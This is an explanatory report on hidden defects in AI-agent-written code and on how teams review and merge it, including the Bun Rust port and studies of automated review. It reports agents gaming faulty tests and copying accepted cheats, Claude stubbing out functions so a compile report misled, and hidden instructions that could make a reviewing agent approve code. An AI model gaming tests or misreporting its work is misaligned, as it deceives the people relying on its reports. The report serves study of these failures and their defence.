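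Telling agents to avoid wordy and over-engineered code lowered erosion from the start. For GPT-5.5, the average fell from 49% to 21%. But the instructions generally didn't slow the decline from one stage to the next, and GPT-5.5 passed everything at only 9.2% of stages when given them. Newer models didn't consistently write tidier code. OpenAI's models improved, from 73% erosion for GPT-5.2 Codex to 49% for GPT-5.5, while Anthropic's got slightly worse between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7. All of these models are older than the best models of late 2026.

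Erosion indicates poor structure but does not count defects. In the 20-request chains, agents built almost as well on correct agent code as on human code, which suggests that poor structure does little harm to the next request. However, those agents started from projects designed by people, an advantage that the agents studied by Orlanski and colleagues lacked. *EvoWeb* (2026) had agents extend 32 web applications over 320 requests. Problems were most common where features from different requests had to work together, and runtime errors became more frequent as requests accumulated.

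### Security after repeated edits

For *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation* (2025), Shukla, Joshi and Syed asked GPT-4o to improve each of ten pieces of secure C and Java code ten times in a row. They did this with four kinds of prompt, which produced 400 versions, and nobody corrected anything between rounds. The number of critical vulnerabilities rose by 37.6% within five rounds. The average version had 2.1 vulnerabilities of any severity in the first rounds, 4.7 in rounds three to seven and 6.2 in the last three.

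In one sequence, the model was asked to speed up a function that allocated memory safely. It removed a size check in the first round, and by the seventh it had written its own memory manager, which had several bugs that allowed memory to be used after it was released. Requests for new features led to 158 vulnerabilities in total, compared with 38 from requests to improve security.

The study is good evidence that unchecked edits can make code less safe, but weaker evidence that vulnerabilities compound. The vulnerability count rose by 2.6 between the first and middle rounds and by 1.5 between the middle and last rounds. If old vulnerabilities kept generating new ones, the increases should have grown. The pattern looks more like steady accumulation that was starting to level off, though averaging over four kinds of prompt could hide faster growth in one of them.

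*Does Fixing Break Security?* (Agyekum and Santos, 2026) adapted the experiment to the files that set up cloud servers and got a better result. It analysed 5,968 sequences of up to five repairs, in which the AI received a security checker's findings after each round. The share of checks that passed rose from 73% to 83.4% after four repairs, then fell to 82.6% after the fifth.

Repairs broke a previously passing check in 13.8% of the sequences by a loose count and 3.3% by a strict one. The strict count misses some real faults that the loose one includes, such as when the AI rewrites a file with two encrypted storage areas and leaves one unencrypted. Later repairs reversed 36.6% of the setbacks in the loose count.

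Shukla and colleagues gave GPT-4o no such feedback. An outside checker raises the model's *q*, so this difference could explain why security improved in one experiment and declined in the other, but the experiments also used different code, models and measures. Agyekum and Santos scored the files with the same checker that guided the repairs, so they couldn't detect flaws it doesn't look for. Neither study tested a 2026 model.

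### Copying an accepted shortcut

Agents can also pass on shortcuts that their instructions forbid. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them running on the model gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. The instructions prohibited writing code for particular test inputs and required agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. The study counted agents as cheating if they made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by returning the test's wrong answer for that one input.

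Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of each other's code, where code that passed the visible tests was marked as accepted. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

The teammate's cheat explains only part of the rise from 7%. The team instructions also stated that code passing the visible tests is accepted, and 30 of 68 single agents cheated after reading that sentence without seeing any teammate's work. In a later experiment, adding one accepted cheat to the record raised cheating from 44% to 96% for gpt-5.6-luna and from 17% to 58% for gpt-5.6-terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test all 84 times. Other research that Vaid cites found that the older Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the differences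 between models may depend on the setting.

Merged code could have the same effect on agents as an accepted entry in that record. Suppose an agent at the shop can't get a discount test to pass, so it makes the function return $54 whenever the basket holds two $30 lamps. Once a developer merges this, the next agent that can't get a test to pass has an example of what the project apparently allows. The example needn't come from another agent, since 72 of 84 agents still copied an accepted cheat when it appeared in the record as their own earlier attempt.

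Labelling a shortcut as bad may not stop agents from copying it. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the shortcut's acceptance reduced copying only from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw the rejected cheats still cheated. Warnings in a team chat worked well before the system had accepted a cheat, but afterwards 82% of agents cheated despite them. A comment such as "temporary hack, do not copy" could therefore have little effect, although Vaid didn't test comments in a real codebase.

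The results don't imply that one shortcut will spread through a whole project, because the record contained a working answer to the same problem the agents were trying to solve. When agents moved to a new problem in the same conversation, 70% of those who had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those who hadn't. But when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In networks of 256 agents, where cheating had spread between neighbours on the first problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rules on the second.

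Vaid also studied deliberate cheating on problems that agents couldn't pass honestly. Most hidden defects are probably honest mistakes, like the original discount error, and the experiments don't show that accepting such mistakes into a project makes agents more likely to copy them. The experiments also don't show how often a first cheat gets into real code, since Vaid planted it in most of them. Vaid leaves open whether removing a rejected cheat from the record would stop the copying, which is what a team cleaning up its codebase would most need to know.

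## Ways teams merge agent-written changes

A team whose agents write thousands of lines a day can't read all of them, but defects build up if nobody checks the work. Two projects too large to read line by line relied on other evidence. One had an older version of the same program and a large set of tests, and the other had an operator who decided what went live.

### The port of Bun

Bun runs JavaScript outside a web browser, installs software packages and runs tests. People download it more than 22 million times a month, according to *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026). Jarred Sumner created Bun in Zig, a language in which programmers release memory by hand, and memory mistakes had caused many leaks and crashes. The compiler for Rust, another language, rejects many such mistakes. Sumner estimated that translating Bun into Rust would take three engineers about a year.

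From 3 to 14 May 2026, up to 64 copies of Claude at a time translated all 535,496 lines. The work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. He works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he and the company both had an interest in the port looking like a success.

The main evidence that the port worked was Bun's existing test suite. Its developers had written the tests in TypeScript, a form of JavaScript that Bun runs, so the same tests worked on both the Zig and Rust versions. On Linux, the suite made about 1.39 million checks. Sumner merged the port only after every test had passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor. Before merging, Sumner also confirmed by hand that the tests were running, because a skipped test would not show up as a failure.

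Earlier, Sumner had spent about three hours with Claude writing a guide to translating Zig patterns into Rust, then tried it on three of the 1,448 files. For each piece of code, one Claude wrote the translation and at least two others reviewed it in separate conversations. The reviewers didn't see the writer's reasoning and were told to assume the code was wrong. In one case, the new code gave a library memory to close later but freed it immediately, so the library would have used freed memory. The code compiled, but a reviewer caught the bug.

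Sumner also read the agents' output for problems and corrected their instructions when a fault kept recurring. When asked to get the code to compile, Claude had replaced some faulty functions with empty stubs and written long comments to justify workarounds, so a report that the code compiled would have been true but misleading. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within hours. Sumner compared much of the old and new code side by side, but the pull request added more than a million lines, too many to read in full.

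### What broke afterwards

Sumner lists 19 known regressions from the port, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. One involved a line like this:

```rust
debug_assert!(graph.insert_stale(file)? == expected_index);
```

The line adds a file to a list and checks its position. The Zig version always did both, but Rust leaves the whole line out of release builds, including the part that adds the file. So a feature that refreshes a web page while a developer edits it worked in test builds but sometimes failed in release builds. A reviewer who compared the two lines word by word would have found nothing wrong.

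In another case, the port used a placeholder of 64 where the original had 2,048. This cut the number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the new limit. The comment above the placeholder called it temporary, so anyone who read the comment could have caught the mistake.

Sumner released the port in stages. It first appeared in Bun's "canary" version, an early release for people willing to try unfinished software, and Claude Code began using it on 17 June. Prisma, a company that runs customers' applications on Bun, tested the port for the memory leaks and connection failures it had suffered with the old version, then put it into a public beta. According to Bun's release notes, the first stable release, Bun 1.4, added 1,517 tests from the test suite of Node.js, the program Bun is designed to replace. These tests were a useful second reference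 because Bun's developers hadn't written them.

More faults were found after the stable release. *Bun v1.4.1* (2026), the release notes of 4 September, labels at least 14 of its fixes as regressions from version 1.4.0. One fault made web requests time out too early if their limit was four seconds or less. Another stopped Bun on Macs from finding some addresses on company networks. The notes don't attribute these faults to the port, and version 1.4 also added many new features, so some may have had other causes.

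The last Zig release had many bugs too, and Sumner counts 128 that version 1.4.0 fixed. In one test, building the same project 2,000 times in a row used 6,745 MB of memory with the old version and 609 MB with the new one. The port therefore probably made Bun more stable, though all these counts include only defects that somebody has found.

Tests also check little of a program's design. A commenter in the forum thread *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* argues that the port added technical debt because the code isn't yet written the way Rust programmers would write it. When Sumner published the account, about 4% of the code was in blocks marked "unsafe", where Rust's compiler can't guarantee that memory is used correctly. Sumner expects that share to fall as the team reworks the code.

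### Why a port is easier to check than a new feature

An existing program can supply the expected answer for any input, including inputs that nobody thought to test. Suppose the online shop has fixed its discount code and now asks an agent for a faster version. A developer can compare the two:

```python
for _ in range(100_000):
    prices = random_basket()
    difference = new_order_total(prices) - old_order_total(prices)
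    assert abs(difference) < 0.005
```

Nobody has to work out what the 100,000 baskets should cost, because the new version's totals can be compared with the old function's. If the new version discounts items instead of orders, a basket like the one with two $30 lamps will soon produce a different total. When the discount was a new feature, the shop had no old function to compare with, so somebody had to know the rule and think of trying more than one item.

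The old program can also be wrong. If the shop had never fixed its discount, a faithful translation would copy the defect and pass every comparison. Claude copied one such error, an off-by-one list index, from Bun's Zig code. The smaller filename limit made that error reachable, and Rust then stopped the program.

Bun's developers also relied on tests written in advance rather than random comparisons like the one above. Those tests covered only behaviour that somebody had thought to check, so more than a million checks missed 19 regressions.

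In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely Orosz lists three conditions for repeating the result: a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, an extremely robust test suite and a willingness to spend heavily on AI. He also quotes the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto, who considers Fable best at "hard, focused tasks with clear reward functions". Few new features come with a million existing checks, so Bun's success is weak evidence that a team can safely merge ordinary features without reading the code.

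Ferris and Bonilla compare agents with the first compilers, which translated FORTRAN programs into machine instructions. Once checking every instruction became impractical, engineers developed standard test suites, and later compared compilers by running randomly generated programs through them. Ferris and Bonilla acknowledge that the comparison has limits. Unlike a compiler, which translates a precise program, an agent has to guess what a vague request means and may edit its own tests.

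### A platform whose operator could not read the code

In Ferris and Bonilla's case study, the operator of a healthcare platform used agents to build scheduling, payroll and note-taking tools. She had no formal software training and no older version of the platform to copy. The study draws on two interviews with her and six months of project records.

She delegated the coding and most of the technical review but made the decisions with lasting effects herself. She approved or revised each plan, tried the result on a private copy of the platform and decided whether it went live. Agents could propose lessons for the rulebook they read at the start of every session, but she chose which to keep. File permissions and the system's design kept the agents away from live data.

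A second agent reviewed each change without seeing the first agent's conversation. For difficult decisions, the operator put the same question to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, none of which saw the others' answers. After confirming a failure, she had an agent fix it, look for similar problems elsewhere and, where appropriate, add a test.

Ferris and Bonilla compared the resulting checks with four outside sets of security guidance that the project hadn't consulted. The checks covered 69 of 84 items. That is good coverage for checks that mostly grew out of particular failures, but a check can cover an item and still not work. Several did fail, and each failure suggests a question to ask about other checks:

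| What went wrong | What to ask of any check |
|---|---|
| Backup monitors confirmed that steps had happened, but not that a usable backup existed | Does it examine the result itself? |
| An audit stopped running without reporting a failure | Is there proof that it ran? |
| A report calculated its pass rate only from checks that produced results | Would a missing result be visible? |
| A monitor mistook a long-running job for a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the platform | What can it do if it is wrong? |

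Trying the platform worked well for things the operator could see, such as whether a page behaved correctly, but the worst failures involved things she couldn't see. Similarly, the owner of the online shop could find the discount error by putting two lamps in a basket, but checking whether last night's backup is usable would require restoring it to a spare database and counting the orders.

The study covers one person and one platform, and it doesn't show that her methods led to fewer defects. The reviewing agents ran on Claude models, like the agent that wrote the code, so they may have missed the same faults.

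### The case for ending human review

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that most teams should stop requiring people to review code. Reviews are supposed to find defects, enforce standards, spread knowledge and keep a team aware of changes, and Monperrus contends that agents can now do all of this faster and more cheaply. The paper draws on earlier research and reports no new experiment.

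Monperrus starts from the claim that people were never very good at finding bugs in review. Research at Microsoft from 2013 and 2015 found that reviewers mostly comment on style and small improvements and rarely catch deep logic errors. Monperrus argues that agents make this worse because their code looks plausible even when it is wrong, so reviewers approve it once the tests pass. Agents also write code faster than people can read it, so requiring a person to review every change creates a queue, and reviewers under pressure read even less carefully.

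Monperrus proposes that an independent agent review each change. A person would review the change only if that agent was uncertain or the change crossed a set risk threshold. People would still approve some changes, such as new kinds of architecture and regulated code for which a named person is legally accountable.

The description of weak human review fits much of the evidence. At the company that doubled its merged pull requests, silent approvals far outnumbered reviews with comments. Apparently, no human reviewer reported any of the 74 live credentials that Sakib and colleagues found. But teams can safely end human review only if agents catch the problems that people currently catch.

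Monperrus's main evidence of agents' ability is SWE-bench, where an agent fixes a problem that has been described to it, but a reviewer has to notice problems that nobody has described. The agents in *FeatureArc* were much better at fixing their errors than at noticing them. METR's maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI fixes that passed SWE-bench's tests.

Monperrus also argues that human review is no longer worthwhile, because people catch fewer and fewer defects that agents miss. The paper includes no count of these defects, but a company could get one by having people review a random sample of changes that an agent had already approved.

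Another weakness of involving people only when an agent flags a change is that they won't see errors the agent fails to recognise. An agent that read the shop's faulty discount code and accepted the comment above it would confidently approve the change. Monperrus acknowledges that a model may silently approve a change that a person would have questioned. He proposes requiring several independent agents to agree and training them to admit uncertainty. He also concedes that an attacker could hide instructions in the code to make an agent approve it, and that no complete defence exists.

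### Studies of automated review

Automated review is already common. Microsoft's *Enhancing Code Quality at Scale with AI-Powered Code Reviews* (2025) reported that the company's AI reviewer covered more than 90% of its pull requests, or over 600,000 a month. In *Agentic Code Review*, Osmani writes that agents now take part in more than one in five reviews on GitHub. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) found that bots reviewed 20.1% of pull requests from agents and 10.0% of those from people.

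AI's effect on review speed varies. In *The Impact of Large Language Models (LLMs) on Code Review Process* (2025), pull requests took a median of 9 hours to resolve when developers used GPT and 23 hours when they didn't. But developers may have used GPT on easier changes. Atlassian reports that its own AI reviewer, which it sells, cut resolution time by 30.8%. At Beko, an electronics company, the average time to close a pull request rose from 5 hours 52 minutes to 8 hours 20 minutes, according to RDEL's *How do AI code reviews impact engineering teams?*. Developers there acted on 73.8% of the automated comments, which takes time but may have improved the code.

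The largest study, *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review*, followed 1.02 million pull requests in 207 open-source projects from May 2022 to February 2026. It measured the number of days from opening to decision per thousand changed lines. This figure fell from 8.5 to 6.0 in projects that adopted AI reviewers gradually, and from 10.4 to 5.9 in projects that quickly adopted agents as reviewers. It did not change significantly in projects that had relied heavily on earlier, simpler AI reviewers. Review quality did not improve significantly in any of the three groups.

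This study measures "quality" by six warning signs in the review process, such as a missing description or a change of more than 500 lines, and doesn't count defects. Most of the difference between reviews with and without AI came from one sign, the same reviewer handling at least half of an author's pull requests. It appeared in 16% of human-only reviews and an average of 53% of those involving agents. A project that sends every pull request to one AI reviewer will show this sign however good the reviewer is. The study therefore gives no reason to think that faster decisions brought better reviews, but it also doesn't show that more defects got through.

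How agents sped up the decisions is more worrying. In most of the reviews that an agent started or that involved several agents, the agents inspected the change and posted a summary, and a person then replied with one short comment. In one example, the person couldn't reproduce the bug but thought the fix looked "very reasonable", and the project merged it. That person was relying on the reviewing agent's report just as a developer relies on the coding agent's report.

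Companies' own measures can miss this problem. According to *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*, GitHub tests its AI reviewer on known faults. In real use, it tracks developers' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions and whether they resolve flagged issues before merging. A reviewer that correctly flagged a misspelt name but missed the discount error would do well on both of the real-use measures.

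A reviewer that sees only the diff also can't consult the rest of the project. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* found that 6.5% of 92,042 comments on lines in agents' pull requests named existing code outside the change. The odds of such a comment were 1.35 times as high for each tenfold increase in the number of code files. A diff-only reviewer could check one file of the Bun port well enough, but might not notice that a new function duplicates one elsewhere in a large project.

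### Shared blind spots

Adding more AI reviewers helps less if they all tend to miss the same defects. Suppose each reviewer misses 30 of every 100 defects. If their mistakes are independent, two reviewers both miss only nine (0.3 × 0.3 × 100). Now suppose that 15 defects are invisible to every model of that family, and each reviewer misses another 15 of the remaining 85 at random. The number that both miss is

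15 + 85 × (15 ÷ 85)² ≈ 17.6.

That is almost twice as many. Adding a third independent reviewer would reduce the missed defects from nine to fewer than three, but adding a third reviewer from the same family would still leave more than 15 undetected.

Nobody has measured how many mistakes current coding agents share with the agents that review their work in ordinary use, but the number is unlikely to be zero. *Confident and Wrong* found that even different models often failed on the same problems. Bun's reviewers couldn't see the writer's reasoning, which removed one source of error, and they caught real bugs. But they were still copies of Claude, and some errors got past both them and the tests. Monperrus acknowledges the same risk and recommends specialised models for security review. A model from another company, a program that follows fixed rules or a person who knows the customer's request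 would probably share fewer of the writer's mistakes.

Many teams don't have agent-written code reviewed independently. In a survey by LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, 47% of respondents let agents review code the agents had written, and only 14% had consistent standards. CodeRabbit, which sells an AI code reviewer, sponsored the survey and could gain customers if these figures worry managers.

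Agarwal and colleagues analysed 3,100 articles and online discussions about code review and concluded that AI can improve or harm software depending on the team's expertise and how the team organises review. These sources record what practitioners believe, so the conclusion still needs testing. But it suggests that teams should choose their merge rules carefully, as well as their agent.

### Small changes and review by risk

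GitHub's *The executive's guide* recommends keeping changes small enough to review properly, even though AI makes large ones easy to write. A reviewer who finds a fault in a 50-line change also has little code to search for the cause. LLVM, an open-source compiler project, advises new contributors to start with small changes that they fully understand.

The evidence suggests but does not establish that small changes are safer. Sakib and colleagues found security weaknesses more often in agents' longest pull requests, but longer changes have more places for a weakness. Splitting work also adds work, since each piece needs a description, a test run and a decision, and it can hide faults that involve more than one piece. For example, the shop's free-delivery code looked correct on its own and went wrong only because it used the faulty discount function.

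Some teams decide how closely to review a change by how much harm it could do, because even a small change can be dangerous. If a team merges 100 changes a week and each takes half an hour to review properly, reviewing them all takes 50 hours. If 20 of those changes affect payments, passwords or the database, a person could review those 20 and a random tenth of the other 80, which takes 14 hours.

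Reviewing a random tenth of the changes classed as safe tests whether the risk rule works. If the sample includes a serious defect, the team should widen the rule. But even if the team finds no defects in 32 sampled changes over four weeks, the defect rate among these changes could be as high as about 9%.

Agents' faults seem concentrated enough to make this approach worthwhile, since Liu and colleagues traced all the new issues they found to under a tenth of commits. A team would still have to identify the risky changes in advance, and it could misclassify one. For example, a change to a test may look harmless but let defects into the payment code the team is trying to protect, so tests for high-risk code should count as high-risk too.

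### Independent tests and attached evidence

Passing tests are better evidence when the agent that wrote the code didn't also write the tests. Before giving the agent the task, the shop's developer could write down that two $30 lamps should cost $54. A test of that example would catch the discount error, however the agent interpreted the request. The agent shouldn't be able to change that test without a person's approval.

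This takes a few minutes for a simple rule and much longer for a complicated one. A developer who misunderstands what the shop wants will also write the wrong example. Bun had the best version of this safeguard, because its tests existed before Claude translated any code. No trial in the evidence above compares how many hidden defects reach customers with and without independent tests, so the case for them rests mainly on examples and on the reasoning that independent mistakes are unlikely to coincide.

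A pull request can also include evidence that reviewers can inspect for themselves. For the discount, that could be a short table produced by the shop's build system:

| Basket | Expected | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| One $50 item | $45 | $45 |
| One $30 item | $30 | $30 |
| Two $30 items | $54 | $60 |

The defect is easy to see in the last row. The merge request should also identify the version of the code that produced the results, so reviewers don't have to rely on the agent's claim that it tested the final version. The expected values should come from a person or the original request, because an agent that misunderstood the rule would enter $60 as both the expected and the actual result.

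Ghostty, a terminal program that Hashimoto started, has a stricter policy on AI-written contributions. Contributors must test the code themselves and may not submit AI-written code for a type of computer they can't test on. This makes contributing slower, and maintainers can't easily confirm that someone ran the program, so a claim of testing is easier to invent than evidence from a project's own build system.

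Better records seem to help people find errors. In the experiment by Queen and colleagues, reviewers with full records and an audit agent found far more of the planted errors than reviewers with only a paper and its code. But the experiment involved research claims and eight people, and its design makes it impossible to tell how much the records helped apart from the audit agent.

### Named owners and gradual release

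Several open-source projects hold a person responsible for whatever an agent contributes. LLVM requires contributors to review AI-written code before they ask anyone else to, and it treats the contributor as the author. Under the Linux kernel's guidelines, only a person may add the "Signed-off-by" line, which certifies that the contributor has the right to submit the code. That person must also review any AI-written parts and take full responsibility for them. Contributors should name the AI tool on a separate "Assisted-by" line.

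A named owner has a reason to understand the code because they have to answer questions about it and fix faults later. The rule also protects maintainers from people who submit AI output they haven't read and leave others to check it. It takes little effort for the project, but it shifts work to the owner and depends on contributors being honest about what they read. An owner with too many changes may approve them without reading them. Amazon's reported sign-off rule would have created the same risk. The public evidence doesn't show that naming an owner reduces defects.

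Some projects refuse AI-written contributions altogether. The Linux distribution Gentoo and the computer emulator QEMU both adopted bans, partly over copyright concerns. A ban is hard to enforce, and the project loses any good work that agents could have done.

Gradual release limits how many people a missed defect can harm. A company gives a change to a small group first, watches for trouble, then extends it to everyone. It should also be able to turn the change off quickly, for instance with a setting that restores the old behaviour. Bun's port was available first in a canary version, which some users ran for weeks before the stable release. Gradual release delays the change and adds the work of running two versions at once.

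A small first group can easily miss a rare fault. If a fault affects one customer in 500 and the shop tries a change on 100 customers, the chance that it affects any of them is only 18% (1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰). With 1,000 customers, the chance is 86%. Turning a change off also doesn't undo everything it did, such as deleting a database.

The $6 overcharge raises no error, so somebody also has to notice it. During the promotion, the shop could count orders that totaled more than $40 before any discount but were charged at full price. That count should be zero, so a single sale of two lamps for $60 would reveal the defect. Somebody has to write the check from the shop's original rule, because a check copied from the agent's code would have the same fault.
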